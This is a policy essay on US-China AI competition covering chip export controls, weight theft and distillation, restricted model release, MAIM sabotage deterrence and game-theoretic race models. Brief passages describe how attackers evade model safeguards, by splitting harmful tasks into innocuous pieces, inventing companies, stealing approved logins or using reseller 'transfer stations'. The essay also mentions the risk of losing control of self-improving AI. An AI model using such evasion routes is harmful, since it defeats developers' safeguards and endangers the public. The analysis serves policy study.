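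The tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Huawei has depended on foreign suppliers for it. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processor parts from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

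Imports could therefore change China's position quickly. An H200 has about the same raw speed as an H100 and more memory. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add the equivalent of two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output.

The gap also shows in individual data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from the rooftop cooling equipment, then inferred which chips would fill the buildings from what Huawei was selling shortly before each one opened. They put the site's computing power at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, or about 3 to 12 per cent given the uncertainty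 in the Horinger estimate alone. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

A shortage of chips, rather than electricity, holds Horinger back. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of Chinese power generation that could help China narrow its AI gap with the US. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more practical to run, but it can't make up for a lack of chips. In September Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

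All these figures concern large models and large numbers of users. The software that guides a drone runs on a small chip that is much slower than those the export rules cover. Even a very large model, once someone else has trained it, can run on a few dozen data-centre chips.

### Copying a model

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief an exact copy without the cost of training. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers can limit who handles the file and how much data can leave the computers that hold it. It is hard to know how well these limits work, because the owner still has the model after a theft and may never notice. The government stopped enforcing the licensing category for model weights in 2025, and the November export rule formally removed it. The removal probably makes little difference to theft, because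 people stealing weights would not apply for a licence.

An imitator can distil a stronger model by asking it a large number of questions, without any break-in. In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, over millions of exchanges. They got round geographical restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared bulk subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route whenever one was blocked.

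The agencies also say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, but their evidence for this is weaker. The advisory's list of American models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those models came out in August and September 2025, after that period and many months after R1's release. The campaigns may well have happened as described in other respects, but the advisory isn't a reliable guide to how much they contributed to each Chinese model.

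Chinese officials reportedly replied in talks in July that distillation is a standard technique. They have a point, since the advisory itself calls it legitimate and useful, and American developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The complaint is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors. One unnamed American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The same investigation, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, presents distillation partly as a way to make up for the shortage of chips.

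Distillation is hard to stop, whoever is right about permission. The agencies advise developers to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected imitators so that the answers are less useful for training. A developer that suspects the wrong customer, however, will be selling bad answers to an honest one. Even a successful imitator needs compute to train the student model and run it for many users.

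### Restricting who may use a model

Some actors would rather use a model than copy it. Developers can refuse dangerous requests from everyone, or give their most dangerous capabilities only to vetted customers. Anthropic does both with a single underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is available to the public with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for it.

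Fable's safeguards have to detect dangerous requests from any user, and an attacker can try to evade them by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Restricting access to Mythos depends on Anthropic recognising dangerous customers, but an attacker can invent a company or steal an approved user's login. If the advisory is right about transfer stations, a market already exists for getting past the simpler checks on ordinary accounts. The Russia-linked hackers who used Claude for espionage also had access for a while.

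Screening also keeps out defenders. A large security company can apply for access, but a small hospital may never learn that it can. The developer can approve more people, but each extra login gives a thief another way in. Restricted release makes most sense when a few organisations can protect many others, for example by fixing widely used software.

### How open weights bypass these restrictions

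Restricting access works only while users have to go through the developer. Users can run an open-weight model themselves, so the developer has no account to close and no usage records to read. Without those records, hostile operations are also harder to notice early.

Open-weight models can gain skills from closed ones through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The American agencies say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, an earlier public model from Anthropic. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models. If the accusation is correct, some of the skill in a model that Anthropic can monitor is now in one that nobody can monitor. The transfer is partial, because the new model learns only from the answers it sees and the original refuses some questions. But general programming skill transfers easily,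 and finding security holes relies heavily on it.

For cyber operations, restricted release delays outsiders only until an open-weight model catches up. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that lag at six to seven months. The estimate compares models' capabilities and does not measure how well a particular group would use them. An experienced intelligence service could do a lot with the weaker model immediately, while an amateur might struggle even with the stronger one.

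Open weights also have benefits. A small country can run an open-weight model without relying on a foreign supplier, and defenders can use one on classified networks that they could never connect to an outside company.

### Patching before attackers catch up

A head start of half a year is useful only if defenders use it to find flaws, write and test fixes, and install them on every vulnerable machine. A good model greatly speeds up finding flaws and can help write the fixes. Installation is often the slow part, because hospitals and power companies can't switch off important equipment whenever an update appears, and some of their equipment is too old to receive one.

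The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how attempts to deny hostile actors the means can fail. The US National Security Agency had secretly used a flaw in Windows, for which Microsoft released a fix in March. Hackers published the agency's attack tool in April. In May someone used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the fix. The US government later blamed North Korea, which had not needed to develop the tool itself.

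Publishing a fix can help attackers at first, because comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals the flaw. AI makes that comparison faster. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws, software makers fix 90 per cent of them within six months, and owners install 80 per cent of those fixes. When attackers catch up, 280 flaws are still open. An attacker who will accept any target will probably find a way in, but one who needs particular machines, such as those controlling a power grid, has a much harder task than before. Defenders should therefore use their head start to secure those machines first.

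Unlike the other barriers, hardening still works against someone who has smuggled chips, stolen a model or downloaded one, and it works without identifying that person. It also gives developers their best defensive reason to build stronger models, and NSA officials have made that case for Mythos. But this reasoning fits software better than biology. A company can update a million computers in a night, whereas a new vaccine takes far longer to test, manufacture and distribute, so safeguards on models and controls on laboratory materials matter more in biology.

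### Do chip controls backfire?

Critics of the chip controls say the controls create the rival they are meant to hold back. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, and their money pays for better Huawei chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia earns money from the sales he defends ($2.4 billion of licensed chips for China in the quarter that ended in October), but the argument is still plausible. As China depends less on American technology, Washington has less to threaten or offer. Beijing may also conclude that the Americans want to keep China permanently behind, and refuse to negotiate with them about AI.

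Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes the opposite view and doesn't want the United States to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He too has a commercial interest, since the controls hold back Anthropic's competitors. The case for his view rests on how far behind China is in chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, but argued that the more important American advantage was in total compute. A country with more chips can run more experiments and more copies of a finished model, so it can get much more out of AI even if its models are no better than its rival's.

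The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That fits Epoch AI's figures, which put three million H200s at more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. The Council also says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. This looks exaggerated, because a hundredfold increase on Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would equal 88 million H100s, nearly four times what Nvidia is producing this year. Huawei can't realistically grow that fast, but Nvidia's output is closer to 25 times Huawei's than to several hundred times.

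The H200 episode offers a rough test of the objection. When Washington relaxed its controls in 2026, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own industry rather than go back to relying on Nvidia. This suggests that selling chips now would create little lasting dependence. The controls may still have done harm, since four years of them may be why Beijing no longer trusts the supply, and a sudden change in American policy would not restore that trust. Even with more customers, Huawei could not quickly get the memory and chipmaking machines it lacks.

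The worry that chip controls hinder agreements is harder to answer. A country that is far behind has good reason to reject a deal that would freeze the gap, and if an agreement ever relied on counting chips, foreigners would find it harder to trace the ones that country made itself. But withholding chips also gives the United States something it could offer in return for restraint. Washington has made little use of this, loosening and tightening the rules mostly for reasons of trade and domestic politics, without tying access to any limit on military AI. Chip controls provide time but sacrifice some trust, so they are much more worthwhile if governments use that time to negotiate.

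### How long each barrier holds

The table gives rough estimates of how long each barrier delays a hostile actor. The best-supported figures are Huawei's lag behind Nvidia and the open-weight gap in cybersecurity. The rest depend on how skilled and determined the actor is.

| Barrier | Rival great power | Smaller hostile state | Non-state group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Three to four years in chip quality, less in model quality | Years for training a frontier model, little for running one | No added delay, since it could not train one anyway |
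| Protection against theft and distillation | Probably months for each new model | Months, or until another country shares a copy | Until someone publishes comparable weights |
| Restricted release | Weeks to months, with false accounts and its own models | Up to about half a year for cyber abilities | About half a year for cyber abilities |
| Patching and hardening | As long as defenders keep finding and fixing flaws first | The same, with fewer skilled attackers to hold off | Longest, provided that basic fixes are in place |

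These delays can't be added together, because an actor will take the quickest route open to it. A three-year delay from chip controls matters little for a group that can download a suitable model after six months. It matters much more for a government that wants to train a frontier model and run millions of copies, because stealing or distilling a model doesn't supply the chips needed to use it on that scale.

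## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Chip controls may delay a rival great power by a few years, but they don't stop it from building, and they place no limit on the country that imposes them. A government that fears another's AI project may therefore want to be able to disable it. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence based on that ability in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In this theory, no power makes a bid for AI dominance because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

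MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay for the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the forecast into three claims: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China would therefore sabotage the American project, and the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. If all three are true, no American superintelligence project goes ahead without other countries. A reader who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should put the chance of all three being true at only about 34 per cent.

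The first claim depends on how much a lead in AI is worth. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, an essay with Delaney, Wildeford doubts that one state could gain a decisive advantage, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a few months could be enough if the leader starts an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research and development. AI systems would design their successors at machine speed, and the leader might pull far ahead or lose control of its AI. Either outcome would threaten its rivals, so recursion is what they most want to deter.

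The possible responses escalate from spying to covert interference that degrades a training run, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres or the supply of chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a similar escalation and suggests that states may end up threatening each other in this way by default. It adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects.

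Under the MAIM proposal, governments should make their threats more predictable by explaining the steps of escalation in advance, tying them to specific national security interests and continuing to discuss what would trigger them. Governments should also avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty, but the more stable versions add inspections and other forms of verification.

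### How strong the threat has to be

Suppose a government is considering a bid for dominance. Let G be its gain if the bid succeeds and C the cost of being sabotaged. A rival has a chance d of detecting the project in time and a chance s of stopping it once detected. The rival therefore stops the project with probability ds, and the government can expect (1 − ds)G − dsC from going ahead. If giving up the bid is worth zero, the threat deters only when that amount is negative:

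ds > G/(G + C)

With G = 10 and C = 1, the right side is 10/11, or about 0.91. A rival with a 90 per cent chance of detecting the project and a 90 per cent chance of then stopping it has only a 0.81 chance of doing both, so the bid goes ahead. To deter the bid, the rival would need slightly more than 95 per cent on each.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues that a government that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival wrecks. Sabotage would then add little to what a government loses by trying, which is why C is low in this example. As C approaches zero, the required probability approaches 1. If C were 10, a probability just above 0.5 would be enough, but sabotage that damaging would probably have to destroy much more than the AI project.

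A larger prize also makes deterrence harder. With G = 100 and C = 1, the threshold is 0.99. This is a problem for MAIM because its case rests on superintelligence being an enormous prize. That belief makes a rival desperate enough to strike, but it also makes the leader willing to accept a very high chance of failure.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop the bid. A government that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on protection, which slows its research. Its reaction to the first mild interference reveals how determined it is. They also doubt that any state would continue despite a firm and escalating response. The point about slowing research is reasonable, but slowing a bid achieves less than deterring it.

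Their suggestion that rivals should threaten only the riskiest methods helps more. A government that holds back can then keep an ordinary AI programme that its rivals tolerate, instead of being left with nothing. If that programme is worth 4, the threshold falls to (10 − 4)/(10 + 1), or about 0.55, and the rival that reached 0.81 now succeeds. But restraint is worth less if the rival might sabotage the ordinary programme by mistake. A one in four chance of that lowers the value of restraint to 2.75 and raises the threshold to about 0.66.

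The government's fear of losing control can also lower the threshold. Suppose its leaders think a project that escapes sabotage has an even chance of producing an AI they cannot control, and they value that outcome at −8. The expected gain from avoiding sabotage then falls from 10 to 1, and the original threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.5. Evidence that recursion endangers whoever attempts it could therefore strengthen deterrence more than a better way of breaking into data centres would.

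### Whether the rival would carry it out

The threat also fails if the side making it would rather accept the risk of the project than the risk of retaliation. Let p be the chance that the project would succeed if left alone, L the threatening side's loss if it did, r the chance of retaliation and R the harm from it. Sabotage is worthwhile when spL exceeds rR. The table uses invented numbers, with L at 100 and p at 0.3.

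| Response | Chance of stopping the project | Loss avoided | Expected harm from retaliation | Would the rival do it? | Could it reach the 0.91 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert interference | 0.4 | 12 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | Yes | No |
| Open cyberattack | 0.6 | 18 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | Yes, narrowly | No |
| Physical attack on data centres | 0.95 | 28.5 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | No | Yes, with near-certain detection |

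With these numbers, the only response strong enough to deter the bid is not believable. Different numbers could produce a response that is both strong and believable, but the two are likely to remain in tension because more damaging attacks usually invite more retaliation. Repeating the covert attack would help. Three independent attempts, each with a 40 per cent chance of success, would stop the project about 78 per cent of the time, although a target that noticed the first would presumably defend itself better against the second.

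*Against racing to AGI* (2025) broadly favours deterrence because the threat of sabotage slows both sides, whereas a race speeds both up. But it also says deterrence could weaken if AI improves monitoring and cyber defence so much that covert sabotage stops working. Governments would then have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

### Seeing a project in time

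Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that an AI project's progress is harder for a rival to observe reliably than the MAIM paper acknowledges. Poor information affects both conditions in the illustration, because it lowers the chance of timely detection and leaves the rival unsure how close the project is to success. In the table, a physical attack becomes worthwhile only if the rival puts the project's chance of success above about 53 per cent. A rival that waits for that much confidence may act too late, but acting on less could mean attacking a harmless project.

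Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM, because governments with poor information would be tempted to strike early even if no one had proposed MAIM. They also think that frontier projects are currently fairly visible, because the data centres are huge and give off a lot of heat, and most companies' security is lax enough for a capable state to get in.

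Data centres are hard to hide, but what happens inside them matters more. Satellite images like those of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia can't show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new model. A spy inside the company might find out, so MAIM without a treaty relies on espionage continuing to work.

David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before a rival had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Both estimates are forecasts, since nobody has observed a full recursion. As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest setting an earlier line with a wider margin, which makes mistakes less harmful but restricts more ordinary research.

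### Where the line lies

Abecassis's fuller critique, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), compares the proposal with the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named one, a large fleet of AIs developing the next generation without human help. They add that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. When a red line is hard to put into words, they say, an early and limited act of sabotage can show that a project has gone too far.

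The power grid is a weak comparison, partly because the absence of a blackout may only mean that nobody wanted to cause one. A blackout is also obvious to both sides, even if they disagree about how large it must be to justify war. AI research, by contrast, can become automated one task at a time while people still approve the results, so a developer could honestly deny that its research was "fully autonomous" when human review was little more than a formality.

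In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. He expects many discoveries to take years to yield any practical advantage. If so, no single advance would let one country dominate, and no single moment would justify an attack. He also sees little sign that the US or Chinese government believes such a moment is near.

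If Mazarr is right, MAIM has no good trigger, but there is also less for it to prevent. The danger is greatest if he is wrong and governments discover it late. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, gives the end of 2028 as his median date for full automation of AI research. On that forecast, governments have about two years to agree on what to watch for.

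### Dispersing and hardening projects

A government can reduce its vulnerability by spreading an AI programme over many sites. Mazarr recalls the RAND critics' argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in buildings that are hard to put underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting everything would take so much time and effort that the project would fall behind.

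The argument that sabotage would work is stronger for China, which has only a few very large AI data centres, than for the United States, which has many more. An attacker might set back China's frontier AI development by disabling a few sites. The threat is therefore barely mutual, and China has a strong reason to disperse its data centres.

Two proposals from 2026 recommend the protection that governments would limit under MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring AI-related conflict by making the American AI ecosystem resilient without interrupting its progress. Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, includes concealing, dispersing and actively defending AI facilities, and building spares. He would combine this with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI progress.

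The disagreement is about what an adversary would infer from a well-protected data centre. In the MAIM proposal, heavy protection suggests that its owner is preparing a bid for dominance that nobody will be able to stop. In the RAND analysis, it suggests that the government can wait in a crisis because it does not fear losing everything to a surprise attack. Both inferences are plausible, and a rival can't easily tell which is correct.

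Security against theft creates a similar problem. Measures that keep model weights from terrorists and criminals could also prevent the foreign intelligence gathering that is supposed to keep MAIM stable. Inspections could help by letting a rival learn some facts about a project without letting it copy the model.

### How sabotage could lead to war

Attacking the wrong project, or the right one at the wrong time, could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Rehman and colleagues warned that governments unable to recognise the critical moment would watch each other with near-paranoia. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase that Mazarr repeats. The owner of a project close to success would also have a reason to hurry, since superintelligence might make it possible to block the attack.

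Hendrycks and Khoja accept that mistaken attacks are a serious danger, but they think the danger is worse without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. An agreed ladder gives governments steps to take before that point. They also reject the RAND description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", and apply those words to the bid for dominance. In their view, disrupting such a bid would be self-defence.

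MAIM could add to the fear of a rival's superintelligence, though Hendrycks and Khoja are right that it is not the source, since that fear would exist without any doctrine. A credible threat of sabotage takes preparation, which may include secret access to the other side's data centres. A government that finds such access can't know whether it is meant to deter a future project or to begin an attack tomorrow. The calming parts of MAIM, such as inspections and regular talks, need both sides to cooperate, but either side can prepare sabotage alone, so the threats may be in place well before the safeguards.

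*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives three precedents for sabotaging a dangerous programme: Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. They show that governments will take such risks, but none of the targets could reliably have retaliated against American cities with nuclear weapons. The Allies were also already at war with Germany. Sabotage did not stop North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, and the United States was at war with Iran in 2026. A Chinese attack on American data centres, or an American attack on Chinese ones, would be much riskier.

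### How far the nuclear comparison goes

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD was fairly stable because a first strike could not disarm the victim, so neither side needed to strike first, whereas MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to a first strike. Wildeford and Delaney add that nuclear retaliation was more reliable than sabotage would be, and that a nuclear attacker was easier to identify.

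Hendrycks and Khoja say that such criticisms hold MAIM to the wrong standard. They intended the comparison with MAD as a teaching aid, and MAIM stops a project before it succeeds, whereas MAD relies on retaliation after an attack. The sabotage does not have to be traceable, because it stops the project whether or not anyone knows who did it. They add that MAIM would need to last only a few years, until governments had built a more verifiable system.

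This reply corrects the comparison, but if MAIM is a form of preemption, the long nuclear peace is little evidence in its favour. Traceability also matters more than the reply suggests, because limited sabotage can serve as a warning only if the victim knows that it was sabotage, who did it and why. Engineers might mistake covert interference for a fault in their own software, or a government might blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

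A superintelligence might also be much more dangerous to its owner than a nuclear weapon is. Kokotajlo makes this point in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* and adds that a leader could use superintelligence, unlike a nuclear arsenal, to seize power at home. These dangers give a government reasons to limit its own project regardless of its rivals, and deterrence works best when it reinforces such reasons.

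Other specialists think MAIM exaggerates how much AI can change the military balance. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites it as an example of the hype about military AI. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI would let a state escape nuclear retaliation. If he is right, states have less to gain from a bid for AI dominance and less to fear from a rival's, which weakens the case for MAIM. Its proponents, however, are trying to persuade leaders that the stakes are high.

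### Using the threat to hold up an agreement

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, uses the threat of destroying compute differently, to protect an agreement between the United States and China. Under its recommended course, Plan A, the two countries delay superintelligence to 2040. They track nearly all AI chips, let each other's inspectors into the data centres and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together. Neither side therefore has to guess when an unregulated project has gone too far.

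Companies would keep adding chips during any long slowdown. If the agreement then collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute as when it stopped, and could go much faster. Plan A addresses this with the threat that a collapse would trigger the destruction of data centres built since the deal. According to 80,000 Hours, each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new sites. The new sites could also be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed.

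This arrangement makes both conditions for deterrence easier to meet. Inspectors raise the chance of detection, and a working kill switch makes sabotage almost certain to succeed. Retaliation is also less likely, because both governments have consented to the arrangement and the target is an empty building in Mongolia rather than a city. The government also gives up less by showing restraint, since its companies keep a valuable AI industry under the agreement.

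A false alarm, or a hacker who gained control of a kill switch, could still destroy an enormous amount of computing power, and the owner might secretly disable the switch. Resetting compute to its level before the deal would restore the American lead in chips, so China could lose more than the United States if the deal collapsed. That gives China a strong reason to comply, but it may make China reluctant to sign, or doubtful that the United States would stay.

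Hidden chips also limit the arrangement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, gives the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The group calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That calculation depends on how efficiently developers can train a dangerous model. If better algorithms eventually made an ordinary university's hardware sufficient, no one would know which buildings to inspect or destroy. Plan A tries to slow this progress, but a commenter on the group's announcement argued that it would still leave researchers too free to spread their discoveries.

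The group gives something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does. Sabotage threats cannot create the political agreement that Plan A needs, but they could help maintain it by making cheating less attractive than waiting for the shared limit to rise.

### What companies could still compete over

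The MAIM proposal is meant to let AI development continue. It belongs to a wider strategy that includes staying competitive, and the line it proposes would let companies improve products, cut prices and find new uses for their models. In the simple illustration, this competition makes deterrence easier, because a government with a profitable AI industry has more to lose from a reckless bid.

But many companies expect to rely on the activity that MAIM would punish. Hendrycks and Khoja say most frontier developers are planning for a recursion, and Anthropic has told investors it must build AI that improves AI. A company that stopped short of recursion would have to trust its competitors to stop too. Its government would probably have to enforce the limit, since Washington can't reassure Beijing about research it doesn't supervise.

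Having several competing companies also makes a country harder to deter. Suppose five American developers each attempt a recursion, and China has an independent 95 per cent chance of detecting and stopping each one. Its chance of stopping all five is about 77 per cent, below the 91 per cent threshold. Merging the companies into one national project would make their work easier to monitor, but rivals might see the merger itself as the start of a bid for dominance.

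Good intentions would do little to protect a safety-focused developer from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, and a company's promises would reassure it even less. If the safety-focused developer were in the lead, it would be the first target. The argument that responsible companies should reach superintelligence first therefore fits poorly with MAIM, under which no country's company may reach it alone.

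Under Plan A, existing companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would keep training and selling models, according to Astral Codex Ten. They would have to use monitored data centres, stay under the shared limit and publish their research methods. They could still compete on price and reliability, but no company could gain a large lead in capability.

The resilience proposals restrict companies the least. Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind, and Frelinger and Mueller want to protect its technological progress. This approach may lower the risk that one government attacks another's data centres, but the companies using those data centres would still have as much reason to hurry.

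## Why a race can reduce safety: the formal models

A company that wants to be first might hurry by hiring more engineers rather than by cutting safety. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when it would cut safety. A game-theoretic model lists the players, their options and what each outcome is worth to them. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. These models show which facts about the real race would make it more or less dangerous, but they can't measure how dangerous it is.

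### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, and much later work builds on it. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

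Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The leader chooses safety s. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI is safe times the value of a rival's success. The follower could instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then be safe with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. It stays behind as long as

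s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from letting the leader win and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from overtaking, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader tried a safety of 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by waiting and 0.4 by overtaking, and the leader would lose the race. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety drops to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent. These results match Armstrong and colleagues' rule for public information. With this gap, the leader can choose complete safety and still win only if enmity is 0.2 or lower.

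The follower never wins in this equilibrium, but its wish to win limits how careful the leader can be. Good intentions would therefore be of limited benefit to a safety-focused developer in the lead if the company just behind were desperate to overtake it, though a bigger lead would let the developer be safer.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means capability matters much more than cutting corners. The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 1.5.

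| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% chance of disaster | 33% | 30% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Enmity raises the danger because a follower that hates to lose will accept more risk to win, and the leader then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. Extra teams make a close contest more likely, because the average gap between the two most capable teams is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams. When µ is 1.5, the gap falls from 0.5 with two teams to 0.25 with five.

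More surprisingly, teams can have more reason to cut safety when they know more about each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know how capable anyone is, including itself, can't tell whether cutting safety would change who wins, but it knows the cut would make its AI more dangerous if it won. When everyone's capability is public, a close follower knows exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win, and the leader knows this too.

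There are exceptions. At an enmity of 0.5, the table shows slightly less danger when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and the strongest of five teams is seldom weak. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

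Each team in this model chooses its safety only once, so no team can slow down after seeing a rival do so. This probably weakens the results as evidence against Kreps's view that a fast race is safer if the racers are open about their progress.

### How much a race might speed things up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies that each divide their compute between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The race runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe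 would be 4.1 per cent.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusts the strength of the competition until the racing companies choose to spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore can't show that the real race is that fast or dangerous. It is more useful for comparing reasons to hurry and possible remedies.

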